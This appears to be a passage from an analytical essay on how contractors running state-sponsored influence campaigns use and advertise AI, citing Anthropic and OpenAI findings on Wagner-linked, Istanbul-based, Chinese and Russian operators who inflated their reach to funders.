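Governments often pay private firms to run influence campaigns, and these contractors don't want the public to notice their use of AI. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator who produced material for a radio station that the Wagner mercenary group had founded told Claude to remove anything that made the text look machine-written. But contractors have good reason to mention AI to funders, because it sounds modern and cheap to someone choosing between bids.

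The clearest example is a network of about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters, which Anthropic traced to a technology company in Istanbul. The company advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven" system in its documents. Its dashboards showed clients millions of views, a figure that came from the company's own tools, but Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had reached real communities. The company also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. A Chinese contractor who spied on Uyghurs in Syria likewise drafted sales brochures for government clients on the side.

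There is good evidence that Russian groups boast to their funders, but less evidence that they boast about AI. In 2024 journalists obtained internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm behind a long-running campaign of fake news sites. The political scientist Thomas Rid, who studied the documents, concluded that the firm was better at impressing its funders than at persuading Europeans, and that it used alarmed Western coverage as proof of its success. OpenAI had caught the same campaign using ChatGPT that year. The Russian drone freelancers claimed to have funding from the defence ministry and two state technology programmes. Anthropic couldn't confirm this, and such a claim is useful to a small team looking for its next client.

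A contractor that promotes its use of AI to funders is seeking prestige with a very small audience in order to get paid. Unlike a leader who values AI for what it symbolizes, the contractor would drop it as soon as funders lost interest, and would claim to use more AI than it did. Only an AI company with a leaked proposal could detect the exaggeration, by comparing the proposal with the firm's account logs.

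Contractors can also keep a state sponsor from becoming frustrated. A ministry learns that its methods are failing only if someone tells it, and the people who know are contractors who want their contracts renewed. Anthropic found that most of the influence content it uncovered drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest audiences came through state radio and television. A sponsor who saw those results might well want something new, but one who is shown a dashboard with millions of views will probably order more of the same.
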